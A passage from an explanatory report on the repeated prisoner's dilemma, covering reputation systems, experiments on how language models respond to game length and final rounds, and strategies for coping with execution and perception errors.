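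The errors matter to the proof because without them, the population could welcome newcomers and distrust them only after a round in which someone had defected. With errors, somebody in a large population defects by accident in almost every round, so the population would nearly always distrust newcomers anyway.

### Records, identities and deposits

A shared record lets future partners punish a defection that the victim can't punish itself. It turns a series of single encounters into something close to a repeated game, and it can make up for an agent's lack of memory. The record has to be accurate, and partners have to consult it. Friedman and Resnick assume that the system records every action. eBay relied on users' comments, and its founder had to urge users to report bad experiences, apparently because they feared a bad comment in return. If agents can freely take new names, the record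 preserves only good reputations, because an agent with a bad one can start again under a new name.

Persistent identities can close that gap without revealing who anyone is. Friedman and Resnick propose that an intermediary issue each person only one certified name for a given setting, such as an auction site. To get it, the person proves her true identity but submits the new name in encrypted form. The intermediary signs the name without being able to read it, like signing a carbon-lined envelope with the name sealed inside. Other players then defect against anyone without a certified name. In the model, this restores full cooperation apart from errors, and newcomers no longer have to accept defection from established players before being treated cooperatively.

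The scheme depends on a true identity that is hard to duplicate and on an intermediary that never certifies the same person twice. Operators can easily copy software agents, so certifying each running copy would achieve little. The certificate would have to belong to the operator, who would be responsible for all the copies. Using one certificate across a wider setting makes a bad reputation harder to escape, but it also links activities that people may want to keep separate.

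Even a permanent name doesn't deter an agent from defecting when it knows it is about to leave. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which players can sell their names when they leave, which gives them a reason to protect their reputations to the end. But the buyer acquires a reputation it hasn't earned.

An entry fee can replace dues. It puts a price on each new name without any mistreatment of newcomers, and nobody has to judge conduct. But the same fee is a heavier burden for some players than for others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the fee would have to be about 111 to deter the rich from defecting and buying a new name. The poor would not join at that price, because a lifetime of cooperation is worth only 10 to them.

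Unlike a fee, a deposit is returned to honest players. It can also work in a last round or a single encounter, because the punishment doesn't depend on meeting again. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defection gains at most 2 points in a round, so if every defector loses the deposit, a deposit of more than 2 makes cooperation the better choice whatever the partner does. If only half of all defections lead to a loss, the deposit must exceed 4. Someone has to hold the money and decide who defected. Friedman and Resnick prefer entry fees for this reason, since internet users often distrust central authorities. The players also have to accept the verdict when they can't tell a defection from an accident.

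## How language models treat the length of the game

People cooperate more when a game ends at random than when they know which round is the last, and they cooperate even more when the random ending is likely to be far off. Several experiments have examined whether language models respond to game length in the same way.

### Strategies for "several rounds"

Most of these experiments count the moves models make during play, but Pal and colleagues reported in early 2026 that they had asked five models for their strategies directly. They asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The prompt called the actions L and R, used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and described the length of the game only as "several rounds". The model had to answer with a single letter. The table shows how often each model cooperated when asked each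 question 50 times. As before, the first letter of an outcome is the model's own move.

| Model | Round one | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
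| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

The researchers chose settings that make a model's answers nearly deterministic, so a count such as 27 probably results from small variations that changed the answer rather than from a plan to randomise.

Whether these strategies are equilibria depends on the length of the game, which the prompt left open. All five are equilibria in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's are when the stopping probability is 0.01, which gives 100 rounds on average. Claude's strategy fails narrowly. Against Forgiver, a constant defector scores about one point more than a cooperator over the whole game, out of roughly 300.

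### Stating a stopping probability

Pal and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, saying that the interaction would end after each round with a probability of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. The shorter the expected game, the less forgiving a player can be without losing out, so the researchers expected cooperation after a defection to become rarer as the probability rose.

Claude gave the same answers at all four stopping probabilities. Llama had been much more forgiving when the prompt said only "several rounds", but it used grim trigger at all four probabilities. GPT-4o became more forgiving, moving from strict grim trigger to sometimes cooperating after mutual defection, with no steady trend across the four probabilities.

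Only Gemini and GPT-5 responded in the expected direction. Gemini cooperated in the first round nearly always when the stopping probability was 0.01, but less than half the time when it was 0.5. GPT-5 still cooperated in the first round at 0.5, but after a round in which it had exploited its partner, it returned to cooperation in only 9 of 50 trials, compared with 43 of 50 at 0.01.

Yet neither of these two models had an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values. Llama, whose strategy did not depend on the number, had one at all four, and GPT-4o had one at every value except 0.5.

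This odd result comes from how quickly each model returns to cooperation after both players have defected. Take a player that opens with cooperation, keeps cooperating after mutual cooperation and always retaliates. Let r be its chance of cooperating again after a round of mutual defection. A partner that always defects gains 2 points each time it exploits this player and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection that follows. Defecting therefore fails to pay only if the partner can expect at least one such round. The first takes place with probability δ, and each leads to another with probability δ(1 − r), so the expected number is δ/(1 − δ(1 − r)). That is at least 1 only if

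r ≤ 2 − 1/δ.

The table compares this limit with the models' actual rates of cooperation after mutual defection.

| Stopping probability | Highest safe rate | Claude | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 100% | 98% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |

GPT-5 became less forgiving, but its forgiveness rate fell much more slowly than the limit. Llama stayed within the limit without adapting, because grim trigger deters defection whenever δ is at least 1/2, and a stopping probability of 0.5 gives a δ of exactly 1/2.

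Gemini failed for another reason. It sometimes opened with cooperation and sometimes with defection, and this mixture is a best reply to itself only if both openings earn exactly the same payoff.

A strategy that fails the equilibrium test may fail against very few opponents or against all of them. Pal and colleagues drew a million random memory-one opponents and counted how many earned more against a model's strategy than the strategy earned against itself. For Gemini, the share was at most 0.05% up to a stopping probability of 0.2, and about 5% at 0.5. For Claude, it was 2% at 0.01 and rose to 22%, 50% and finally 100% as the stopping probability increased. At 0.5, any defection against Forgiver raises the defector's expected score, because the defector gains 2 points immediately and loses at most 3 in the single round of retaliation, which has only a 50% chance of happening.

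At the low end, fifty cooperative answers out of fifty can't show that GPT-5 exceeds a limit of 99%, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 93% to 100%. The conclusions at 0.2 and 0.5 are much better supported.

Stating the probability didn't always help, either. When told that the probability was 0.5, GPT-4o gave a strategy that was not an equilibrium, although the grim trigger it used when the prompt gave no probability would have been one even at 0.5.

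A larger temptation to defect changes the incentives much as a shorter game does. In another set of trials, the payoffs were T = 10 + x, R = 10, P = x and S = 0, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ ≥ x/10. As x rose from 1 to 9, Gemini's cooperation in round one fell from 46 of 50 trials to 5, and GPT-5's cooperation after mutual defection fell from 49 to 24. Claude's answers again did not change, so it seems to apply one rule to games of this form, regardless of their length or the temptation to defect.

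### The same partner, or a new one every round

Tewolde and colleagues, whose models played each other, also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. They found that setting it to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 made no difference to cooperation between fixed partners.

This is weaker evidence of insensitivity than it looks. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger and tit-for-tat both need a δ of at least 1/2 to deter defection, so all three values are well above the threshold. To make cooperating worthwhile, a player needs to be 43% sure that its partner uses grim trigger at a δ of 0.7, and 11% sure at 0.9. A drop of that size is associated with more cooperation in human experiments, but a model that expects its partner to reciprocate has good reason to cooperate at all three values. Values below 1/2, where cooperation stops being an equilibrium, would have been a better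 test. Pal and colleagues didn't go below 1/2 either, except in a separate test of a single encounter. Tewolde and colleagues cite Pal and colleagues' study as showing the same insensitivity, but it showed this for Claude and not for Gemini or GPT-5.

The models did much worse when they met a new partner in every round and could see the partner's record. In theory, such records can sustain cooperation about as well as a fixed partner does. One version of the experiment showed only what the partner had done in recent rounds. The other also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done in their own past rounds, which helps a model tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection. Payoffs in the table run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

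| Setting | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner throughout | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with the partner's own record | 0.32 | |
| New partners, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | |

The fuller record didn't help, although the margins of error of the two results overlap. The models seem to have had trouble using records at all. They cooperated less with an agent that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no history yet, and they defected in 80 to 100% of cases against an agent that had just defected. Another model classified their written reasoning and found that, with changing partners, they mentioned uncertainty about what the others would do in 58% of decisions and hardly ever mentioned reciprocity.

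With changing partners, the models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't explain it. One possible reason is that shorter games contain a larger share of early rounds, in which partners have little or no record, and the models treated those partners best.

The last column of the table comes from a simulation of what happens when users switch to models that earn more. It starts with equal shares of the six model configurations. At each of 1,000 steps, configurations that earn more than average gain share and the others lose it. In single encounters, defectors profit from cooperative models until the cooperative models disappear, and the average payoff falls almost to zero. With a fixed partner, models that cooperate with each other earn the most and displace those that don't.

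No model learns in this simulation; it only shows which of the six existing configurations would spread. A strategy's success in such a contest also depends little on whether it is an equilibrium. When Pal and colleagues ran 15 tournaments between the strategies they had inferred, Claude won 12, nearly always with Forgiver, because none of the other four models exploited Forgiver's weakness. Adding a single player that always defects could have changed that result.

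In *Strategic intelligence in large language models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros ran selection contests of this kind with different termination probabilities, in which pairs of older language models played against ten fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. According to Pal and colleagues' summary, the Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, Claude was a forgiving reciprocator, and OpenAI's models were relatively cooperative. The models saw up to 20 rounds of history, so their rates of cooperation after each outcome describe how they played against these opponents and are not strategies in the sense of the first table.

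### A known last round

To test backward induction, Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other and copies of themselves for 10 rounds. In one version they told the models that the interaction would last 10 rounds, and in the other that it would last at least 10. Each of the 15 pairings played one game per version, with the full history in the prompt.

When the game lasted "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated in every round. When it lasted exactly ten, four of them still did, but GPT-5 defected in the last round of each game. This earned it 32 points against another model, compared with the 30 it would have earned by cooperating throughout. It earned only 28 against its own copy because both defected in the last round.

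GPT-5 therefore took only one step of the backward argument. If it had expected its copy to defect in round ten whatever happened, it would have defected in round nine. But cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is the best reply to a partner that uses tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so the behaviour makes sense for an agent that expects others to reciprocate without thinking about the ending.

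A much larger study found more variety. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the number of the current one. In the ten-round cooperation games, which include four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three patterns of behaviour stood out:

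| Pattern | Models | Cooperation before the last round | Cooperation in round ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates to the end | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 99–100% in round one | 56–57% |
| Defects at the end | Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round one, above 54% through round nine | 0% |
| Defects throughout | GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also belongs to the first pattern, with 59% in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also dropped to zero in round ten. Other models fit none of the three patterns. For example, GPT-4o Mini's cooperation fell gradually, and DeepSeek R1's stayed at a middling level throughout.

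The patterns don't follow the developer or the generation in any simple way. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round in Pal and colleagues' study, but its successor never did in Affonso's. The full GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds in the first study, while its smallest version hardly cooperated in the second. How one model plays the endgame is therefore a poor guide to how the same company's next model will play it.

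Affonso compares Claude's 57% cooperation rate in the last round with that of people, who typically cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a known last round, and even less in the experiments of Embrey and colleagues. But Claude's rate averages over very different partners. The most recent models played only against fixed strategies, including one that always defects, and played each combination of game and strategy once. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 93% of the time after a partner had cooperated and under 5% after it had defected. If Claude treated round ten like any other, it would cooperate 57% of the time when about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine. That is plausible for this mix of opponents, so the drop from 99% in round one need not be a response to the game ending. Claude's last-round cooperation with a partner that has always cooperated may also be well above 57%.

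The rates also combine games with different incentives. In one, players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total. Taking as much as possible is not always the best choice, even in the last round, so zero cooperation is the wrong benchmark for that game. The trial counts are another reason for caution, because the two parts of the design reportedly contain 54,560 and about 3,300 trials, but the reported total is 51,906. These problems probably do not explain the contrast between Claude and Gemini 3 Pro, because both played the same games against the same fixed opponents.

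### What "unknown" means in a prompt

Experimenters can leave the length open in several ways, and each gives a player different grounds for expecting another round.

A prompt that specifies only "several rounds" gives no probability that the game will continue after each round. The experimenter may have chosen a fixed length without revealing it, and a player that suspects this might reasonably become more wary as the rounds go by. Whether a model's strategy counts as rational then depends on the length the researcher assumes. For example, the answers from five models were all equilibria for an endless game, but only two of those answers were equilibria for a game of about 100 rounds.

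"At least 10 rounds" guarantees ten rounds but leaves open whether more will follow, so a player in round ten can't be certain of another. The games between the five models ended after round ten, but no model defected in anticipation. This is also evidence against the idea that models assume a game will probably last ten rounds because so many published experiments use that length.

Only a stated probability matches the repeated-game model with a constant δ. Even then, a language model may respond more to the mention of an ending than to the number. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) found that GPT-4 defected in every round when told about a termination probability, even a very small one. By contrast, Pal and colleagues report that GPT-4o and other newer models kept cooperating. Telling Llama and GPT-4o that the game might stop changed what they did after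 a defection, in opposite directions for the two models, but the size of the probability had little consistent effect.

The goal stated in the prompt also matters. In the "several rounds" version, adding the instruction to maximise one's own points made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect in all 50 first-round trials, while GPT-5 and Llama still always cooperated. Yet Tewolde and colleagues gave all their models this same goal and saw considerable cooperation under repetition. Their prompt was more explicit about later rounds, most of their models reasoned before answering, and most were newer, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. But the results are consistent with the possibility that some models treat repetition as a reason to cooperate only when the prompt draws attention to it.

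Comparisons with people face the same problem, because people in experiments learn about the ending from instructions, dice and practice games. In *Beyond Nash equilibrium*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) adapted human experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors into text with the same payoffs and instructions. According to Pal and colleagues, the models used some of the same rules of thumb as people but applied them more rigidly and adjusted less to context. A model that starts each game with no memory of earlier ones also can't gain experience, which matters because in human experiments the continuation probability had much of its effect only after players had played several games.

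### Why models cooperate in the last round

The usual explanation, that models don't use backward induction, can't explain cooperation in round ten, because defecting in that round is best whatever a player expects its partner to do. It may explain why GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro don't defect earlier.

Most of the models can work that out. When Pal and colleagues described a single encounter with no further interaction, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 8. Llama cooperated in all 50, so its cooperation in round ten needs no special explanation. It is unclear why Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defected in a single encounter but not in a last round with the same payoffs.

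The models that cooperated in round ten may not have noticed that it was the last. The prompt gave the total length near the top and the current round number near the bottom, and it required a one-letter answer without explanation. GPT-5, the only model that defected, had its internal reasoning set to high. But in Affonso's experiments, the prompt put the two numbers side by side and the models could reason in writing, and the Claude models still cooperated more than half the time. An oversight might explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, but probably not those for the later models.

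Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training has made its models value cooperation for its own sake. In the last round, the Claude models still wrote about fairness and mutual benefit in their reasoning, while the Gemini 3 models wrote about trust and reputation up to round nine and then about strategy and defection. Affonso acknowledges that the Claude models may simply not be inclined to apply backward induction. A general preference for cooperation also fits badly with the results from single encounters, where Claude Sonnet 4 always defected and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so consistently in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues. Both results would fit a narrower disposition not to defect against a partner that has cooperated so far. If Claude Sonnet 4 has this disposition, it is not very strong, since one sentence about maximising points was enough to make the model defect from the start,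 even after a round of mutual cooperation.

Models may also be imitating their training text. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that models did best on the prisoner's dilemma because it is so common in published texts. If models were copying how people play, they would defect far more in the last round than most of them did in the ten-round games. Copying the advice in the literature could lead them to cooperate, because tit-for-tat and similar rules are usually described as responses to a partner's previous move, with no mention of a final round. A model that had learned such a rule would keep cooperating after nine cooperative rounds, and would also ignore the stopping probability and the size of the temptation.

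A fixed rule of reciprocity is the simplest account of Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour, which matched that rule in all three tests. It doesn't explain GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, which changed their behaviour when the game reached its end. The rule could have come from training on published games or from training to be cooperative. An experiment could distinguish a learned rule from loyalty to a partner by keeping nine rounds of cooperation in the record and replacing the partner with a stranger for round ten. A model that only continues the pattern should still cooperate, while one that is loyal to its partner should defect, as it does in a single encounter.

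## Errors and forgiveness

So far in this report, almost every agent has made the move it intended and seen its partner's move correctly. Real agents make two kinds of mistake. In an execution error, an agent intends one action but carries out the other, for example when a software fault blocks a payment. In a perception error, the agent acts as it intended but its partner observes something else, for example when the payment arrives but the partner's log fails to record it.

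After an execution error, both agents know which move was played, even if only one knows it was a mistake. A perception error leaves them with different records. If B misreads A's cooperation as defection, A remembers mutual cooperation while B remembers cooperating with a defector. Neither can tell from the moves alone that something went wrong, but B could find out by checking its payoff, which would be 3 instead of 0. Perception errors therefore matter most when payoffs arrive late or pass through the same unreliable channel as the moves.

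### Two tit-for-tat players after a mistake

Suppose A and B both use tit-for-tat and A defects by mistake in round three. They then take turns defecting, as they would after a deliberate defection, and average 2.5 points each per round. If B instead misreads A's cooperation in round three as defection, the same alternation starts one round later, because B copies the move it perceives.

The alternation lasts until the next error. In each round, one player intends to cooperate and the other intends to defect. The next error is equally likely to make both players defect or to return them both to cooperation. Either pattern then lasts until another error restarts the alternation.

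When two tit-for-tat players sometimes make errors, all four outcomes (CC, CD, DC and DD) are equally frequent in the long run, however rare the errors are. A's move in round 100 copies B's move in round 99, which copies A's move in round 98, and so on, with a small chance at each step that an error flips the move. After enough steps, an even number of flips is as likely as an odd number, so A is as likely to defect as to cooperate. B's move in round 100 comes from a separate chain of copies, so it is independent of A's. Each player therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both tossed coins. Molander (1985) showed in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* that tit-for-tat's performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

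A lower error rate only delays the decline. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, the expected payoff is 2.90 points in round 10, 2.58 in round 50 and 2.38 in round 100. At a 0.1% error rate, the same decline takes about ten times as long. The damage therefore depends on how many errors the players can expect before the game ends. With a 1% error rate, they average 2.90 points a round over the whole game if the continuation probability is 0.9, but 2.53 if it is 0.99.

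### Forgiving at random

Generous tit-for-tat breaks the alternation by sometimes cooperating after the partner has defected. Molander found that some unconditional generosity of this kind repairs the damage without exposing a player to exploitation, as long as g, the probability of forgiving a defection, stays below a limit.

Two kinds of partner set the limit in a game with no end. A partner that defects once gains T − R = 2 points and then, with probability 1 − g, loses R − S = 3 points when the agent retaliates. This is unprofitable or breaks even if

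g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

A partner that always defects gets T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't, an average of 1 + 4g. That is no more than the 3 points from cooperation if

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

The agent has to satisfy both conditions, so with these payoffs it can forgive at most one defection in three. The limit is lower if the game may end before the agent retaliates. At δ = 0.9, it is about 26%.

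At g = 1/3, an error leads to two further defections on average before one of the players forgives, and at g = 0.1 it leads to nine. A higher g repairs errors faster but also lets a partner that never cooperates earn more. At g = 1/3, a constant defector averages 2.33 points a round and the agent averages 0.67, whereas each would average 1 if the agent played tit-for-tat.

Evolutionary simulations have tended to favour generosity when moves are unreliable. *Evolution of Communication in Perfect and Imperfect Worlds* describes a model by Nowak and Sigmund that starts with 121 strategies, none of them certain to cooperate or to defect. Even the strategy closest to tit-for-tat cooperates after a defection 1% of the time. It dominates the population early on, then gives way to a strategy that forgives 10% of defections, and later to a still more generous one.

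### Accepting punishment for one's own mistakes

Contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation after an error without forgiving the error. A player that defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment, just as it would after a deliberate defection, so each player gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. A constant defector never accepts the punishment and gets only 1 point a round.

This works only if both players agree on who made the mistake. The table shows what happens when two contrite players have different records.

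| Round | A slips in round three (A, B) | B misreads A's move in round three (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | D, C | C, C |
| 4 | C, D | C, D |
| 5 | C, C | D, C |
| 6 | C, C | C, D |

In the last column, B defects in round four to punish a defection that never happened. A sees an unprovoked attack and punishes it in round five. B thought the matter was settled, so it takes A's punishment for a new offence. Neither player ever believes it did anything wrong, so neither is ever contrite. If all the errors are perception errors, contrite tit-for-tat makes the same moves as tit-for-tat, and its long-run average is also 2.25.

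### Returning to cooperation after mutual defection

Win-stay, lose-shift restores cooperation after an error without tracking whose fault it was. After a slip or a deliberate defection, both players defect for one round and then return to cooperation (DC, DD, CC). A misreading leads to the same sequence, starting one round later.

The next table compares the rules in a long game. In the two middle columns, both players use the same rule, and each has a 1% chance of an error in each round. The last column shows the average payoff of a player that always defects against the rule when there are no errors. Two players that always tried to cooperate would average 2.99 with execution errors.

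| Rule | Execution errors | Perception errors | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Forgiver | 2.74 | 2.67 | 3.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 2.95 | 3.00 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 | 2.25 | 1.00 |

Grim trigger is the worst rule when errors occur because the first one ends cooperation almost for good, though it is the best deterrent when nobody makes mistakes. Forgiver, the rule Claude Sonnet 4 gave when researchers asked for its strategy, recovers at once from mutual defection but not from alternating defection, so a single error can still start a long conflict.

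The last column shows the weakness of win-stay, lose-shift, which is that a constant defector does as well against it as a cooperator does. Errors give the defector an advantage. At an error rate of 5%, a player that always tries to defect averages about 2.9 points against win-stay, lose-shift, while a player using the same rule averages about 2.8, because each error leads to a round of mutual defection. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, let learning agents play against win-stay, lose-shift with these payoffs. At every positive error rate they tested, cooperation collapsed but the agents' scores stayed high, because the agents had learned to exploit the rule's tendency to try cooperation again.

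How serious this weakness is depends on the payoffs. One round of mutual defection is enough to deter a defector if it loses clearly more in that round than it gained by defecting. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reports that the rule did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with random strategies, mutation and selection.

### Longer memories

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a longer memory can make the punishment severe enough to deter defection without making it permanent. One such rule cooperates only if the two players' moves matched in each of the last two rounds. When one player defects by mistake, the moves are DC, DD, DD, CC. A player who defects deliberately gains 2 points in that round but loses 4 over the next two, and a constant defector averages 2.33 points per round. Two players using this rule still average 2.91 points per round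 with a 1% rate of execution errors. The stronger deterrent adds a second round of mutual defection after every mistake.

Searching for the best rule of this kind quickly becomes impractical as the number of remembered rounds grows. There are 65,536 rules that fix a definite move for each possible outcome of the last two rounds, and about 18 billion billion for the last three. Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017), in *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, therefore started from three properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have. It should cooperate with a copy of itself, return to cooperation after an error, and retaliate enough to make exploitation unprofitable. They then worked out which strategies have all three. In their simulations, cooperation evolved more readily when strategies remembered two rounds instead of one. Remembering only how often the partner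 had cooperated, and not when, did not help in this way.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied strategies that react only to the partner's last few moves. They identified the ones that never defect first and make full cooperation the partner's best reply. These strategies sustain cooperation even if the partner remembers more rounds than the agent using them.

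More complex strategies can still put an agent at a disadvantage. In *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues (2022) compared players with a larger set of strategies, which required more memory, to players limited to a simpler set. The players with more options often did worse, although everyone would have done best if all had used the larger set. Choosing how much to remember can therefore itself become a social dilemma.

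### Tournaments with noise

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared how well generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift cope with execution errors, where a player makes a move it did not intend. They used tournaments, simulations of changing populations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better when they had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. Win-stay, lose-shift was not robust.

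Contrition repairs only the contrite player's own mistakes, so it needs a partner that repairs its own too. Suppose the partner plays ordinary tit-for-tat. If the contrite player defects by mistake, it accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating, tit-for-tat copies that cooperation, and the conflict ends. But if the tit-for-tat player defects by mistake, the contrite player retaliates, tit-for-tat copies the retaliation, and the two take turns defecting. A generous player can end this alternation whichever player made the mistake.

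Knight and colleagues later added noise to their reconstruction of Axelrod's second tournament, giving each move a 1% chance of being flipped. The average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat lost first place. Otto Borufsen's program, which can escape from alternating and mutual defection, came tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues note that the test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have included some error correction if the rules had mentioned noise.

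More forgiveness isn't always enough to win, though. The winner of the noisy tournament cooperated in 61% of its moves, which was below the field's average, while tit-for-tat cooperated in 70%. Programs score points in a tournament by exploiting weak opponents as well as by repairing cooperation with strong ones, and noise gives them more chances to do either. Error correction still seems to have helped some of Axelrod's original entries. In the tournament of 272 strategies, the best of them came sixteenth without noise, fifth with 1% noise and third with 5%.

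Generosity can also help in a tournament without errors, because some programs defect at random or to test their opponents. When Knight and colleagues added zero-determinant and related strategies to Axelrod's field, a generous tit-for-tat that forgave a third of defections came third, just ahead of ordinary tit-for-tat.

### How people respond to unreliable moves

People adapt to noise by becoming slower to retaliate. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a continuation probability of 7/8. In most sessions, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players knew when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had. Both players saw the moves actually made, so these were execution errors.

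A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave their partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. Constant defection was the only equilibrium when the benefit was 3, but the larger benefits allowed cooperative equilibria. Fudenberg and colleagues also ran sessions with a benefit of 8 and an error rate of either 1/16 or zero.

They then estimated which strategies people used in their last four games. They called a strategy lenient if it doesn't retaliate against a first defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after a punishment. Tit-for-two-tats and unconditional cooperation both count as lenient and forgiving. Figures in all but the first two columns are percentages.

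| Benefit to partner | Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/8 | 32 | 18 | 31 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 49 | 62 | 29 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 61 | 60 | 44 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 59 | 63 | 57 |
| 8 | 1/16 | 82 | 82 | 78 |
| 8 | 0 | 78 | 40 | 53 |

Leniency increases most when the benefit of cooperation rises from 3 to 4, the range in which cooperation first becomes an equilibrium. Forgiveness increases more gradually as cooperation becomes more valuable. With a benefit of 8, leniency was twice as high at an error rate of 1/16 as it was without errors. In a questionnaire, many participants said they had attributed a partner's first defection to error. Leniency was lower at an error rate of 1/8 than at 1/16, which Fudenberg and colleagues found surprising and left to later research.

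About two thirds of the participants in the noisy games used strategies that look back more than one round, compared with about a quarter in games without noise. Lenient strategies of this kind were more common than random forgiveness. Nobody seems to have used win-stay, lose-shift, even when the benefit was 8, where it is an equilibrium. That strategy cooperates after mutual defection, which may strike people as strange.

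Leniency also scored well when the benefit was 8. Given the strategies other people used, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points a game, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for constant defection. Yet an estimated 23% of participants always defected. They rarely tried cooperation, so they had little chance to learn that it would have earned them more. With a benefit of 3, constant defection earned the most.

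These estimates assume that each person kept to one strategy in the last four games, and they may have missed rare strategies. But the study has some independent support. FORRT's entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one replication, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, which found a significant effect in the same direction. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, also found that errors made people cooperate less with a partner that followed strict tit-for-tat, and they recommend generosity as a remedy.

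### Deliberate defections that pass for errors

An agent that forgives errors also leaves room for deliberate defection. If nobody makes errors and the agent plays tit-for-two-tats, a partner that defects every second round averages 4 points per round, while the agent averages 1.5.

The limit on forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat removes the partner's reason to defect, but the agent still loses points if the partner defects anyway. If the agent forgives a third of defections in an endless game, a partner that defects once breaks even. The agent loses 3 points in that round and recovers an expected 1.33 by retaliating, which leaves it 1.67 points worse off.

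In the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, this opening existed but was small. The best reply to what people were doing was to defect in the first round and then play a lenient strategy. The best strategy that people actually used earned 5.3% less than this reply when the benefit was 4, and only 0.2% less when it was 8. The researchers estimated that nobody exploited the opening. People who play about ten games have little chance to discover such a small advantage, but a learning algorithm that plays thousands of rounds might well find it, as Mahadew and Shock's agents found the weakness in win-stay, lose-shift.

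## Telling a mistake from an intended defection

Generous tit-for-tat forgives the same share of defections whatever the partner has done before. An agent could instead estimate how likely it is that a defection was intended, and punish only when that probability is high enough. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) criticises tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift for being unable to infer what others have in mind.

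### What one defection shows

Suppose 5% of partners are hostile and intend to defect in every round, while the rest intend to cooperate in every round. Errors flip 5% of all moves. Of 10,000 partners, 500 are hostile, and 475 of those defect in round one. Of the 9,500 cooperative partners, 475 also defect in round one, by mistake. A partner that defects in round one therefore has a 50% chance of being hostile.

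About 451 hostile partners and 24 cooperative ones also defect in round two, so after a second defection the probability that the partner is hostile rises to 95%. This assumes that each partner's intent is fixed. If every partner decided afresh in each round, with a 5% chance of choosing to defect, the first defection would give no evidence about the second, and each would have a 50% chance of being deliberate.

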